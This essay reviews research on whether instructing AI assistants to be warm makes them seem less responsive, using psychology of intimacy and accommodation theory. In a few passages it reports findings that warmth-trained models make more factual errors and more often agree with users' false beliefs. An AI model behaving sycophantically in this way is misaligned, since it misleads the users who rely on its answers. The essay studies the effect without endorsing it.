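# Why instructed warmth can make an assistant seem less responsive

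## Warmth as an instruction and responsiveness as a judgement

Many companies that build AI assistants, such as ChatGPT or Claude, deliberately make them warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, point to OpenAI, which trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", to Anthropic, which wants its models to keep a "warm relationship" with users, and to companion services such as Replika and Character.ai. Developers tend to expect users to feel better understood by a warmer assistant, and users often do. In some experiments, though, people rated the warmer assistant lower, which may be partly because an assistant can sound kind without replying to what somebody said.

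Suppose a user tells an assistant that her report is now due on Friday, that her daughter has a recital on Thursday night, and that she needs help shortening the report. A plain, useful reply might be: "Cut the background to one paragraph, move the methods to an appendix and keep the findings as they are. If you paste the text here, I can mark what to cut."

A warm but generic reply might read: "That sounds like so much to carry, and I'm really glad you reached out! You're doing an amazing job. Be kind to yourself, take it one step at a time and cut whatever feels less important. You've got this!"

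A reply can also be warm and use the details: "Thursday night is taken, so let's finish by Thursday lunchtime. You could cut the background to one paragraph tonight and move the methods to an appendix tomorrow. That leaves Thursday morning for a read-through, and you can go to the recital with the report done. I hope it goes well."

One way to check whether each reply shows that the assistant read her message is to imagine sending it to somebody else. Apart from the clause about cutting, the generic warm reply would suit a user with a broken boiler or a failed exam. The plain reply would suit anyone with a long report, so it answers her request but doesn't address her week. The fitted warm reply would make sense to almost nobody but her. The replies differ in contingency, the degree to which a reply depends on what this user said. Contingency does not require caring phrases. Deleting "I hope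 it goes well" would remove most of the fitted reply's warmth but hardly any of its contingency. Naming a detail does not achieve much alone either, since adding "Good luck with the recital!" to the end of the generic reply would leave the advice just as vague. In *MATE*, Hong, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran long, personal conversations between young Korean adults and OpenAI's model GPT-4o, and one participant complained that the model was "just picking keywords from what I said" and returning surface-level empathy.

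Warmth, then, means the friendliness and good intent that wording conveys, through caring phrases, reassurance, praise and an informal tone. A reader can judge it without seeing what the user wrote, and so can a computer. In the preprint of their paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues describe a score that uses a small language model, GPT-2, to estimate how much likelier a reply is after an opening that suggests closeness than after one that suggests distance. In simplified form, for a reply *r*:

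warmth(*r*) = log P(*r* | "My friend said") − log P(*r* | "The stranger said")

The full score uses several such openings (lover, mentor and idol on one side; enemy, examiner and dictator on the other) but not the user's message.

Perceived responsiveness is a person's judgement that the other party understands, values and cares about them. In psychologists' process model of intimacy, it links telling somebody something personal to feeling closer to them. Only the person who sent the message can make that judgement. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) used a typical measure, six questions asking participants to rate from 1 to 7 how far a chatbot made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for. It is hard to feel "understood" or "seen" by a reply that would suit anyone, but tone alone could plausibly raise the ratings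 for "affirmed" and "cared for". When an experiment reports that warmth raised responsiveness, the average of all six may therefore have risen because the wording got kinder, even if the replies fit the person no better.

There is some direct evidence that automatic empathy scores can differ from users' own judgements. Hong and colleagues ran an established automatic measure of empathy over the conversations of 29 participants, 20 of whom had described the model's empathy as hollow, overly positive or unconditional. Those 20 participants' scores did not differ reliably from the other nine's on any of the measure's four dimensions. With groups this small, the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference, but it does not support treating empathic wording as a substitute for asking the user.

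### How developers add warmth

Developers use "persona" to mean the stable character and manner an assistant gets from its prompt or training. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish persona training from role-play, in which a model takes on the identity of a particular character or a job such as therapist. An assistant with a warm persona is still an AI assistant and still answers questions about tax or grammar, but in a warmer tone. This is instructed warmth, which the assistant produces because of a standing instruction or its training, whatever the user has said. There are four main ways to give an assistant this warmth.

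The simplest is the system prompt, text that the developer places before a conversation to set how the model behaves throughout it. In the prompt for their experiments, which the preprint reproduces in full, Ibrahim and colleagues told the model to act like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", offer reassurance, acknowledge feelings, say "we" and use contractions. They also asked for empathy "specific to the user's situation and emotions". A model that followed that last instruction well would write something like the fitted warm reply, so an instruction to be warm need not produce generic replies. But saying "we" is much easier than working out what a recital on Thursday means for a Friday deadline.

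Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples, changing its parameters so that the new behaviour needs no prompt. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite every reply in a warmer style while keeping its content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies. Warmth scores rose steeply over the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each original model with its version after two passes. The trained models' replies can closely resemble the generic warm reply. When asked whether vegetarian food from shops commonly contains hidden meat, one warm model began by telling the user how glad it was that they had reached out.

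A third method leaves the prompt and parameters unchanged and alters the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found a direction *v* in those activations that corresponds to what they call relationship-seeking behaviour. During a conversation they added a multiple of it, so that an activation *h* became *h* + λ*v*, where λ is the dose. The model behaves normally at λ = 0, is warmest and most sociable at +1, and is cold and formal at −1. This gives the experimenter fine control, and participants cannot easily talk the model out of the behaviour. However, relationship-seeking is broader than warmth and includes humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, so the results apply only partly to friendly wording.

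An assistant can also become warm without being instructed to. Developers collect ratings of its replies from users or paid raters and train it to produce the kind that scores well, usually with a reward model that learns to predict those ratings. If raters like a friendly tone, the assistant learns to use one. Kirk and colleagues found relationship-seeking replies most appealing in single interactions, and they note that developers typically collect ratings in that setting.

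In all of these routes, the decision to be warm comes before the user's message. But their effects can differ, so a finding about one only suggests what may be true of another. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a warm system prompt increased factual errors, as fine-tuning for warmth did, but the increase was smaller and less consistent across models.

The natural point of comparison is the default assistant, the same model without the added warmth instruction, but this default is not neutral. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen over time, with the median 2025 model scoring about 0.28 on their scale. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) gave some participants an assistant with a deliberately neutral tone, and those participants still rated its warmth at 4.49 out of 7. In *AI Companions for Young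 Adult Caregivers* (2026), 21 of the 45 people who talked to an unmodified model described it as "too emotional", compared with 10 of 45 for a version fine-tuned for caregivers. A warmth instruction may therefore be added to an assistant that some users already find too effusive. Defaults differ, however, and in at least one experiment, by Telari and colleagues (below), the default came across much like a version instructed to be factual.

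### The claim and four explanations

The claim is that instructing an assistant to be warm can make it seem less responsive or helpful than the default assistant or a plainer one. Nobody has shown that it usually does. The claim is about users' perceptions, whereas the best-known problem with warmth is reduced accuracy. These can differ, because a user may feel understood by a kind but wrong answer. Ibrahim and colleagues found that fine-tuning for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.43 percentage points on average, and that warm models more often agreed with users' mistaken beliefs.

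Responsiveness and helpfulness should also be treated separately. Over four weeks in Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants who used relationship-seeking models rated them about 10 points higher on perceived understanding, on a 100-point scale, than other participants rated relationship-avoiding models. Helpfulness ratings differed by 0.22 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

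The user may like the generic warm reply less than the plain one because it does not fit her. She asked a practical question, and a consoling reply treats her as more distressed than she said she was. Communication researchers call this over-accommodation, adjustment that the listener perceives as going further than they need or want. If poor fit is the reason, the same words should please a user who did write in distress.

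The problem may instead be repetition. A user may accept one "I'm really glad you reached out," but if she sees it after every message, she learns that it doesn't depend on anything about her. In that case, the remedy is to make replies depend on what she says, and a reply could be just as warm if it also addressed the deadline and the recital.

Another possible explanation is displacement. The generic warm reply spends nearly all its length on encouragement and leaves one vague clause for the report, so the user may rate it lower because it helps her less. If so, adding warm wording to the plain reply's full advice should not lower the rating. This is the explanation that experiments most often fail to rule out, since an instruction to be supportive tends to change what an assistant offers as well as how it sounds.

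The fourth possible explanation is that some warmth is welcome, but the instruction may produce too much of it or repeat it too often. The remedy would then be to reduce the warmth without changing the content. All four explanations can be true at once, and the generic warm reply arguably has all four problems. Distinguishing them is useful in practice because each calls for a different remedy.

### Experiments on both sides

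Several experiments find that instructing a chatbot to be warm has the effect developers hope for. The most direct evidence comes from *Can humans feel connected to AI?* (Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva, 2026). According to Dolan's report for PsyPost, *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (2026), 163 people in Italy chatted for eight minutes with a chatbot that was prompted to be warm and empathetic, prompted to be factual, or given no special style. The warm version scored higher than the other two on closeness, perceived empathy and satisfaction. In a second experiment with 158 people, the warm style again did better than the factual one, and participants who disclosed more about themselves saw the chatbot as more responsive and felt closer to it.

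In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) prompted a chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth. Compared with minimal warmth, medium warmth raised closeness by 0.60 and usefulness by 0.67 on seven-point scales, and reduced frustration by 0.67. Maximal warmth added little more closeness and no more usefulness. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) had people find an embassy on a map with help from a friendly or a direct chatbot. Those with the friendly chatbot were more satisfied with the communication and succeeded more often, although people given a plain list of directions instead of a chatbot did best.

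Most of these comparisons are between a warm assistant and one that the researchers deliberately made cold or curt. They show that coldness has drawbacks, but not that a default assistant would benefit from more warmth. Telari and colleagues did include the default, and their result is evidence against the claim. Kirk and colleagues' dose curve is also partial evidence against it, since engagement and attachment peaked at λ = 0.5, above the default, before falling at the maximum.

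The unfavourable results also come from confounded comparisons. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) placed an AI teammate in 17 student teams for five weekly sessions. Students rated a supportive version less helpful throughout than a version that challenged their ideas, but the researchers had barred the supportive version from proposing solutions or evaluating ideas, so the displacement of that help could explain the whole difference. The same students called the supportive version a teammate more often, and their teams reported better collaboration at the end of the course. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) reports a pilot for an exercise-coaching chatbot in which the version without empathy received higher median ratings for enjoyment and satisfaction. The empathetic version expressed empathy in every utterance and wrote longer replies, so repetitiveness,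 the amount of empathy or the length of the replies could explain the result.

Yazan and colleagues come closest to separating the elements of the three replies. Their 407 participants discussed a fictional flood-defence budget with an assistant that argued against the experts. Its tone was either neutral or warm (praise for the question, emojis), and its explanations either did or did not draw on the participant's job or hobbies. Warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive, by about seven points on a measure of lost confidence in the experts. Personal references alone also made it less persuasive, but using both together roughly reversed these losses. That fits the idea that warmth needs to be combined with something personal, but persuasion is not the same as responsiveness or helpfulness, and neither warmth nor personal references changed participants' trust in the assistant.

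Hong and colleagues ran one study with GPT-4o's ordinary style of reply, then a second in which the model revised each draft to sound more natural and to offer empathy more selectively. Closeness was higher in the second study after the first stage of the conversation, about fifteen minutes in (2.87 against 2.26 on a seven-point scale), but the difference was no longer significant by the third stage. Among participants whose chatbot had a personality matched to their own, 10 of 16 in the second study found it too positive or too agreeable to feel sincere, compared with 1 of 13 in the first. The two studies used different people, and the revision step changed several things at once, so the complaints cannot be attributed to tone.

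## How a reply comes to feel responsive

In 1988 Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver, psychologists who studied how people come to feel understood, published the interpersonal process model of intimacy, which researchers now also apply to conversations with AI. Many of their colleagues had more or less equated intimacy with self-disclosure, telling somebody personal things. Reis (2007), in *Steps toward the ripening of relationship science*, recalls that he and Shaver developed the model partly to counter that view. Disclosure can go wrong, for instance when the listener didn't want to hear it, and they thought that a lot depended on how the listener responded.

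The process begins when one person tells another something personal, which may be a fact, a thought or a feeling. The other person replies with words, a look or a touch. The first person then interprets the reply, which is the most important step in the model. She will feel closer to the listener if she thinks the reply showed understanding, validation and care. Laurenceau, Barrett and Pietromonaco (1998) define these terms in *Intimacy as an Interpersonal Process*. A reply shows understanding if it accurately captures her needs, feelings and situation, validation if it confirms that the listener accepts and values her, and care if it shows affection and concern. Over many exchanges, these judgements form her general view of how close the relationship is.

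In these terms, the generic warm reply to the user whose report is due on Friday offers validation and care but, unlike the fitted warm reply, gives her little reason to think that the assistant understood her situation.

The person receiving a reply judges whether it is responsive, so the listener's good intentions count only indirectly. Reis describes research on married couples in which one spouse's positive regard made the other happier with the relationship only to the extent that the other felt it. People who are insecure about a relationship can overlook warmth that their partner shows. Reis, Lemay and Finkenauer (2017), in *Toward understanding understanding*, report that feeling understood is only modestly related to actually being understood. This leaves some room for warmth to work even when a reply isn't tailored to what the user said, since a user might apply "That sounds like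 so much to carry" to her own week and feel that the assistant had understood it.

Laurenceau and colleagues tested the model on students' everyday conversations. After every interaction of ten minutes or more, the students rated how much they had disclosed, how much the other person had disclosed, how responsive that person had seemed and how close they had felt. The first study covered 1,494 one-to-one interactions among 69 students over a week, and the second covered 3,955 among 89 students over two weeks. The researchers estimated an equation of roughly this form:

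closeness = b₀ + b₁ (own disclosure) + b₂ (partner's disclosure) + b₃ (perceived responsiveness) + error

If the model is right, b₃ should be positive. Adding perceived responsiveness to the equation should also shrink b₁ and b₂, because disclosure should increase closeness partly by making people feel understood.

Both things happened, although the effect in the first study was weak. In that study, the researchers measured responsiveness with a single rating of feeling accepted, and b₃ was 0.11, so a rise of one standard deviation in feeling accepted went with a rise of 0.11 standard deviations in closeness. In the second study, they averaged three ratings (understood, accepted and cared for), and b₃ was 0.36. The coefficient for the student's own disclosure fell from 0.31 to 0.22, and the coefficient for the partner's fell from 0.40 to 0.32. Perceived responsiveness therefore accounted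 for only part of the link between disclosure and closeness. Each student gave all the ratings at once, so some may have rated a partner as understanding because they already felt close.

The second study also measured disclosure of facts and feelings separately. Disclosing emotions predicted closeness (0.37), while disclosing facts did not (−0.01). Reis and Shaver had expected something like this because they thought a person who reveals a feeling gives the listener a chance to support something central to who they are. A request to shorten a report contains hardly any feeling, so this evidence suggests it would do little for closeness however the assistant replied. An assistant with a warm style has more feeling to respond to when people chat about their lives.

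### Why psychologists put understanding first

Psychologists usually treat understanding as the basis for the other two judgements, because validation and care have to be directed at something. If a friend praises your courage in leaving a job but you were fired, the praise is for something you didn't do. Reis thinks people need real understanding so that others know who they are and will then care for and accept them, according to ExpertFile's *Intimate relationships demand real understanding* (2022).

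Responsiveness also depends on what the listener understands. Reis suggests that a partner's admiration for your love of sushi probably matters less than their respect for how you want to raise your children. By the same reasoning, an assistant that takes account of the recital should seem more responsive than one that repeats the report's title.

In four studies with 945 people in total, Auger, Thai and colleagues found some evidence that understanding has effects distinct from those of acceptance and care. PsyPost's *This simple concept can have a big impact on relationships* describes the first study, in which participants read about a woman called Jane and her partner Mike. In one version Mike understood Jane but wasn't especially caring, and in another he was caring but didn't understand her. Participants thought the relationship was a bigger part of Jane's identity when Mike understood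 her. However, this is quite different from feeling that a reply was responsive, and few people want an assistant to become part of their identity.

In Laurenceau and colleagues' second diary study, feeling understood was very closely correlated with feeling accepted within each student's conversations (0.81), but much less closely with feeling cared for (0.46). So people quite often feel more cared for than understood, or the reverse, as one would expect if some partners are kind without understanding the point. Kindness can also improve one part of the judgement on its own, and nothing in the diaries suggests that people found such kindness worthless.

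### Measuring the judgement

The usual questionnaire is the Perceived Partner Responsiveness Scale, which Reis and his colleagues developed. *Adult attachment and relationship satisfaction among young adults* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes the scale as 12 statements, all positively worded, which people rate from 1 to 7. The Chinese version used in that study includes "My partner truly listens to me" and "My partner understands me". One statement in the English original is about whether the partner "gets the facts right". The University of Rochester's *Research Measures* page describes the scale as a measure of understanding and validation, and does not list care as a separate part.

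In *Toward an optimized measure of perceived partner responsiveness* (2021), some of the same researchers later built a successor from 2,334 people's responses to 246 candidate statements from 19 existing measures. It has eight statements about responsiveness and eight about insensitivity, each rated from 0 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). The responsiveness statements, listed in *PRI Handout* (Crasta, Rogge and colleagues, 2025), include "really listened to me", "tried to see where I was coming from", "took my concerns seriously" and "really got my point of view". None of the eight is about friendliness, affection or praise, so a user could find the generic warm reply pleasant and still rate it low on most of them.

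The insensitivity statements include "dismissed my concerns too easily" and "seemed to ignore the things that were most important to me". Researchers score these separately from the responsiveness statements, so a partner can be rated both fairly responsive and fairly insensitive. That seems useful for studying instructed warmth, because "You've got this!" can sound both kind and dismissive. An experimenter who used only positively worded statements might miss the dismissiveness. The team validated the scale with romantic partners, friends and relatives, so it may not work the same way for software.

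The choice of statements could decide whether an experiment finds a cost at all. Suppose a scale gives equal weight to understanding (*U*), validation (*V*) and care (*C*), so that the responsiveness score is

*R* = (*U* + *V* + *C*) / 3

If the overall score is the average of understanding, validation and care, a warmth instruction that raises validation and care by 0.3 points each lowers the score only when understanding falls by more than 0.6 points. On a scale made up mostly of statements about listening and understanding, a much smaller fall would be enough. Averaging assumes that more care can make up for less understanding. If care only counts when it rests on understanding, that assumption is wrong, and the three scores should be reported separately.

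### Support that misses its target

Research on couples gives good reason to doubt that offering people more support will make them feel better supported. *Safely Testing the Alarm* (Gable, Gosnell and colleagues, 2012) points out that people who believe they could get good support if they needed it tend to have better health and better relationships. The findings on support that people actually receive are much less consistent, with some studies linking it to good outcomes, some to bad ones, and others finding no link.

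Part of the explanation may be that receiving help has drawbacks. In *The Paradox of Received Social Support*, Maisel and Gable (2009) mention that help can lower a person's self-esteem or draw attention to the problem, and that the helper may not be very good at giving it. Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler had suggested in 2000 that people avoid these drawbacks when they don't notice the support. For example, a husband might take over the cooking during his wife's busy week without mentioning it. As Maisel and Gable summarize the finding, support that one partner reported giving was associated with less depression and anxiety when the other partner did not report receiving it than when they did.

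Maisel and Gable suspected that it mattered more whether the support was responsive. They asked 67 couples who lived together to fill in a questionnaire every night for 14 days. Anyone who had told their partner about something bad that day, such as trouble at work, rated three statements from 1 to 5: that the partner had understood them, had made them feel valued for their abilities and opinions, and had made them feel cared for. The partner rated matching statements about what he or she had tried to do. By comparing the two reports, the researchers could identify support the recipient had not noticed. They used days when neither partner reported such a conversation as the baseline, and controlled for the previous day's score on each outcome.

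The first results resembled Bolger and colleagues'. On a five-point scale, sadness was 0.30 points above the baseline when both partners reported support, 0.13 points above it when only the recipient did, and 0.06 points above it when the recipient hadn't noticed. But splitting the days by responsiveness changed the picture, as these differences from the baseline show:

| Outcome | Noticed, less responsive | Noticed, more responsive | Unnoticed, less responsive | Unnoticed, more responsive |
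|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | +0.28 | +0.02 | +0.14 | −0.01 |
| Anxiety | +0.32 | +0.15 | +0.13 | −0.01 |
| Feeling connected | −0.48 | +0.17 | −0.23 | +0.06 |
| Feeling secure | −0.21 | +0.09 | −0.14 | 0.00 |

The "noticed" columns cover days when only the recipient reported support, and use the recipient's ratings of responsiveness. The "unnoticed" columns use the provider's ratings of their own efforts.

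When people noticed support and found it less responsive, they were sadder and felt less connected to their partner than on days without a support conversation. When they found it more responsive, they felt more connected and were no sadder, though still somewhat more anxious, perhaps because something bad had happened that day. People were saddest and felt least connected when both partners thought the support had not been very responsive.

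Given Bolger and colleagues' finding, an assistant that gets on with the work and leaves out phrases like "I'm here for you" could well spare a user some of the downsides of being helped. But people who don't notice support can't credit the helper with understanding, and Maisel and Gable's figures are consistent with this. More responsive support raised connectedness when people noticed it (+0.17), while the rise for unnoticed support (+0.06) was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If developers want users to feel understood, users have to be able to see that the help fits their situation. "Thursday night is taken, so let's finish by Thursday lunchtime" shows this in a few words without declaring support.

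Bad days may simply attract more support, or unhappy people may judge their partners more harshly. Maisel and Gable checked the second possibility and found that a person's mood on one day did not predict how responsive they found their partner the next day. For the first, they cite other researchers' computer simulations, which suggested that the link between support and distress was unlikely to be spurious. Neither check rules out an effect of mood within the same day. The label "less responsive" covers every day below the sample's average, which for recipients was about 4 out of 5, so it includes days when the partner did reasonably well.

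A bigger limitation here is that the score averages feeling understood, valued and cared for. A partner who was affectionate but missed the point would score somewhere in the middle, as would one who understood but was curt. So the study is evidence that support helps when it feels responsive, but it can't show how people react to warmth that doesn't fit.

### What happens with chatbots

When researchers have applied these ideas to chatbots, the results have mostly favoured warmth. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (2025) draws on fifty years of research on close relationships and concludes that chatbots can be responsive in ways that people perceive as supportive.

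The experiments by Telari and colleagues are the hardest to reconcile with the claim that instructed warmth can backfire. In the first, the warm chatbot scored higher than both the default and factual versions on closeness, empathy and satisfaction. Participants also found it more human-like, as the researchers had intended, and, Dolan reports, thought it more capable of experiencing emotions and came away with a greater sense of belonging and meaningful existence.

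Most of these do not measure responsiveness. A person can enjoy a chat, or think that a chatbot has feelings, without thinking that it understood them. Perceived empathy comes closest. The second study's results include perceived responsiveness itself. There, the researchers varied both the chatbot's style and the depth of the conversation. The chatbot asked either small-talk questions or more personal ones adapted from the Fast Friends procedure, an exercise psychologists use to create closeness between strangers. Depth increased closeness only indirectly. The personal questions led to more disclosure, which increased perceived responsiveness, which in turn increased closeness.

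This is the process Reis and Shaver described, with a chatbot as the listener. But the researchers controlled only the style and the questions, not how much people disclosed or how responsive they found the chatbot, so the later links in the chain are correlations, as they were in the students' diaries. The chain also starts with the depth of the questions rather than the chatbot's tone. It shows that giving people more chance to open up can make a chatbot seem more responsive.

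It is also unclear whether the warm chatbot did better because of its wording or because its replies fitted people better. Empathy has to be about something, so a chatbot told to be empathetic may ask what happened, mention what the user said and react to it, which would raise contingency along with warmth. The factual chatbot's instructions ruled out emotional language, and it is hard to respond fully to somebody's bad news without any. The default chatbot had no such restriction and still scored lower than the warm one, so the restriction can't be the whole explanation. Participants' ratings don't settle the matter, but researchers could use the transcripts to test it by giving independent judges a set of user messages and a shuffled set of replies, and asking them to match the two. If the judges matched the warm chatbot's replies more accurately, the instruction had made them more contingent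 as well as warmer.

Other experiments have the same ambiguity. In *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, Folk, Yu and Dunn had 801 people share good news with a supportive or less supportive partner that they believed was either a human or a chatbot. How people felt afterwards depended on the partner's style, but not on whether they believed the partner was human. But a supportive reply to good news will usually be about the news, so the partner's style and how well its replies fit what people had said probably changed together here too.

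One small experiment separated responsiveness from human-likeness, which Telari and colleagues' warm instructions had combined. In *Exploring user experience and performance of a tedious task through human–agent relationship*, participants rated their closeness to responsive computer agents at 5.47 on average and to unresponsive ones at 3.44. Making the agents more human-like had no reliable effect. The experiment had too few participants to rule out a modest benefit, and human-likeness is not the same as warmth, but the results suggest that people can feel closer to a chatbot without it seeming more human.

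### How responsive chatbots already seem

A warmth instruction has less to add if the model already comes across as caring. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) provides evidence that it often does. Across four experiments, 556 people read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, and they rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate than human replies in all four. In the last two experiments, the human replies came from trained volunteers at a Toronto crisis line.

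Only the fourth experiment measured responsiveness, and its 58 readers knew which replies came from AI. On five-point scales, GPT-4 scored 3.23 for understanding against the volunteers' 2.99 (a difference of 0.51 standard deviations), 3.54 for validation against 3.24 (0.59), and 3.24 for caring against 2.69 (1.02). GPT-4's lead was smallest in understanding and largest in caring, which warm wording conveys most directly.

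This suggests that adding caring phrases may not be the best first step for developers who want a model like this to seem more responsive. Such phrases could still help, because none of the scores was close to the maximum. The replies also don't really represent a default assistant, because the researchers had asked GPT-4 for "an appropriate empathetic response" to each account. That request is itself a kind of warmth instruction, though unlike a system prompt, it applied only to one person's story. It may help explain why Telari and colleagues' default chatbot seemed so much plainer. A model can write very caring replies when asked and still sound factual in a casual chat, in which case a warmth instruction has more to add to the chat.

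The comparison may also favor AI. The readers were judging replies to someone else, and the volunteers, who normally help people by telephone, had to reply in a short written text. The questions about understanding covered things visible in the text, such as whether the reply paraphrased the account or asked for more detail, but the person who had the experience might notice that a fluent paraphrase had missed what mattered.

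Knowing that a reply came from AI also lowers people's opinion of it. In the third experiment, GPT-4's lead in compassion was 0.83 points when readers didn't know who wrote each reply and 0.38 points when they did. Ovsyannikova and colleagues also describe an earlier study of people who received replies themselves. AI replies made them feel more heard than human ones did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI, and with accurate labels the two sources made people feel about equally heard. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 492 participants in which AI created more closeness than human partners did in emotionally engaging conversations, but only when participants believed it was human. People who use an assistant normally know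 it is AI, so the unlabelled results probably overstate how responsive it will seem to them.

### The missing direct test

A direct test of the claim would randomly assign half the users to a model with a warmth instruction and half to the same model without it, then have them rate its responsiveness. No published experiment of this kind appears to have found that the instruction lowered the ratings. Telari and colleagues' first study has the closest design, and its warm version did better on nearly every measure. Kirk and colleagues' four-week ratings of perceived understanding were also higher for the warmer model, though the comparison was with a colder model. The case that warmth can reduce perceived responsiveness therefore rests mainly on research about couples and on the argument that care must be based on understanding. Both make it plausible that ill-fitting warmth won't help, but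 neither shows that it makes an assistant seem less responsive than a plain reply would.

Repeating Telari and colleagues' comparison with a fuller questionnaire would help, but it wouldn't separate the effect of warm wording from the effect of fitting the user's message. A better experiment would give all users the same practical advice, with either no opening, a warm opening written for their own message, or an equally warm one written for somebody else's. If the mismatched openings raised responsiveness scores as much as the matched ones, a warm tone would be enough to raise them. If they lowered scores below those for the advice alone, that would be the first direct evidence that instructed warmth can make an assistant seem less responsive.

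## Over-accommodation and the motives listeners infer

Kind words that don't fit can irritate the person who receives them, and communication accommodation theory offers an account of when and why. The social psychologist Howard Giles began developing the theory in the early 1970s to explain why people change how they speak from one listener to the next. Accommodation means adjusting one's speech to suit the listener. Most people often do this without thinking, for instance by slowing down for a foreigner or using simpler sentences with a child.

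In the 1979 essay *A New Approach to the Dynamics of Speech*, Giles traces much of this to a wish for approval. People tend to like others who resemble them, so sounding more like the listener can help a speaker be liked. This is called convergence, and it can affect accent, speed, pause length or how much people reveal about themselves. Converging takes effort, and speakers may lose some of their own identity, so Giles expects more of it from people who badly need the other person's approval. In *Communication, context, and consequence*, Giles, Coupland and Coupland mention a study in Taiwan in which salespeople converged towards customers more than customers did towards them.

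Speakers can also diverge, or accentuate the differences between themselves and the listener. In an experiment by Giles and Richard Bourhis, people learning Welsh answered questions from a very English-sounding man, who at one point called Welsh "a dying language with a dismal future". The learners' Welsh accents became broader. According to Giles and colleagues, one woman said nothing for a while and then gently conjugated a rather rude verb into the microphone.

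In *Towards a theory of interpersonal accommodation through language* (1973), Giles, Taylor and Bourhis tested whether listeners reward convergence. Eighty English-speaking Canadians who also knew French listened to a French-Canadian student describe a picture of a harbour, and tried to draw it. They knew that he spoke both languages and had chosen which one to use. Some heard him speak French, some a mixture of the two, some fluent English with an accent, and some halting English with a few grammatical mistakes. Listeners who heard the halting English rated him the most considerate and the most concerned to bridge the gap between the two communities. They were also the most likely to use French when they recorded a description for him in return. His fluent English was easier to follow, so they were probably rewarding the effort he seemed to be making.

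If a user writes in short, businesslike sentences, an assistant that converged towards her style would become less warm. An assistant with a standing instruction to be warm instead keeps the same manner whoever is writing. This is closer to what accommodation researchers call maintenance, which means keeping one's usual style regardless of the listener. *The “Dark Side” of CAT*, in Giles (2016), gives the example of a speaker who keeps using somebody's first name or nickname whatever that person would prefer.

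### How much adjustment is too much

Developers presumably intend warmth to adapt to users' needs, but users decide whether it goes too far (over-accommodation) or falls short (under-accommodation). Fowler, Gasiorek and Giles (2025), in *Communication accommodation theory in quantitative research*, stress that no way of speaking is over-accommodative in itself. For example, Giles notes that an older person who is mentally active may find being called "dear" demeaning, while one who is frail and dependent may find it caring.

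The speaker's behaviour can't settle the question, partly because speakers misjudge what they are doing. *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Gallois, Ogay and Giles, 2005) describes a study of conversations between people of unequal status. The lower-status speakers sped up and made their accents more standard, while the higher-status speakers slowed down and made theirs less standard. Both groups thought they were converging, but their speech objectively diverged. The lower-status speakers had adjusted to a stereotype of how high-status people talk.

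Even accurate convergence can go too far. Giles and Smith (1979), in *Accomodation theory*, varied convergence in content, pronunciation and speech rate, and concluded that convergence has an optimal level, so a speaker who converges in every respect won't necessarily make the best impression. Similarly, according to Giles and Ogay (2007), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, native speakers often distrust a foreigner who achieves complete fluency and may see that fluency as controlling. As a general rule, according to Gallois and colleagues, listeners approve of convergence when it leaves the speaker at what feels like the right distance and when they credit the speaker with good intentions.

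Accommodation researchers also distinguish between what people talk about and how they treat each other while talking. In the terms that Fowler and colleagues use, a speaker can adjust the field of a conversation, by choosing content that is relevant to the listener, and its tenor, by being polite or attending to the listener's feelings. For either one, the fit can be written roughly as

gap = adjustment perceived − adjustment wanted

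A positive gap is over-accommodation and a negative gap is under-accommodation. The generic warm reply to the user with the Friday deadline has a positive gap on tone, because she didn't ask for comfort, and a negative gap on content, because "cut whatever feels less important" doesn't tell her what to cut. Averaging the two gaps would make the reply look like a reasonably good fit, even though she would be right to complain about both. Students who found a supportive AI teammate less helpful than a challenging one may have had a similar complaint.

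Both mistakes can come from adjusting to a stereotype. Someone who assumes that old people are frail and slow will probably speak gently to them and avoid saying anything complicated. Giles and Ogay report that younger people tend to choose very simple topics with older people, and to act overly polite or caring, whatever the individual's abilities. An alert 80-year-old then gets more gentleness and less conversation than she wanted, both at once. A developer who tells an assistant to reassure everyone may be making a similar assumption about the typical user. If the assistant follows the instruction literally, it will reassure people who only wanted an answer, and may leave less room for the answer.

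A speaker can make both mistakes with a single word. Giles points out that a carer who calls Mrs. Johnson by her first name to seem friendly may be too familiar for her liking and also fail to show the respect she expects.

### Patronising speech to older adults

Researchers have studied over-accommodation most closely in how people talk to older people, where they call it patronising speech or elderspeak. Giles describes loud, slow speech with a sing-song intonation and simplified words and grammar. Speakers may add endearments, or use first names with people who would prefer "Mr." or "Mrs." They intend some of these features to make speech easier to understand, but the endearments and caring manner express warmth, and most people who talk this way mean well.

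Giles and Ogay nevertheless report that mentally and socially active people generally find patronising speech disrespectful and insensitive, and that most recipients feel less supported and less comfortable than in other conversations. Feeling unsupported is close to feeling that the other person doesn't understand or care, so this is fairly good evidence that a caring manner can make somebody seem less responsive. However, elderspeak also includes loudness and baby grammar, which could be insulting even without warmth. An assistant that tells a capable adult "You're doing an amazing job" has only part of this problem.

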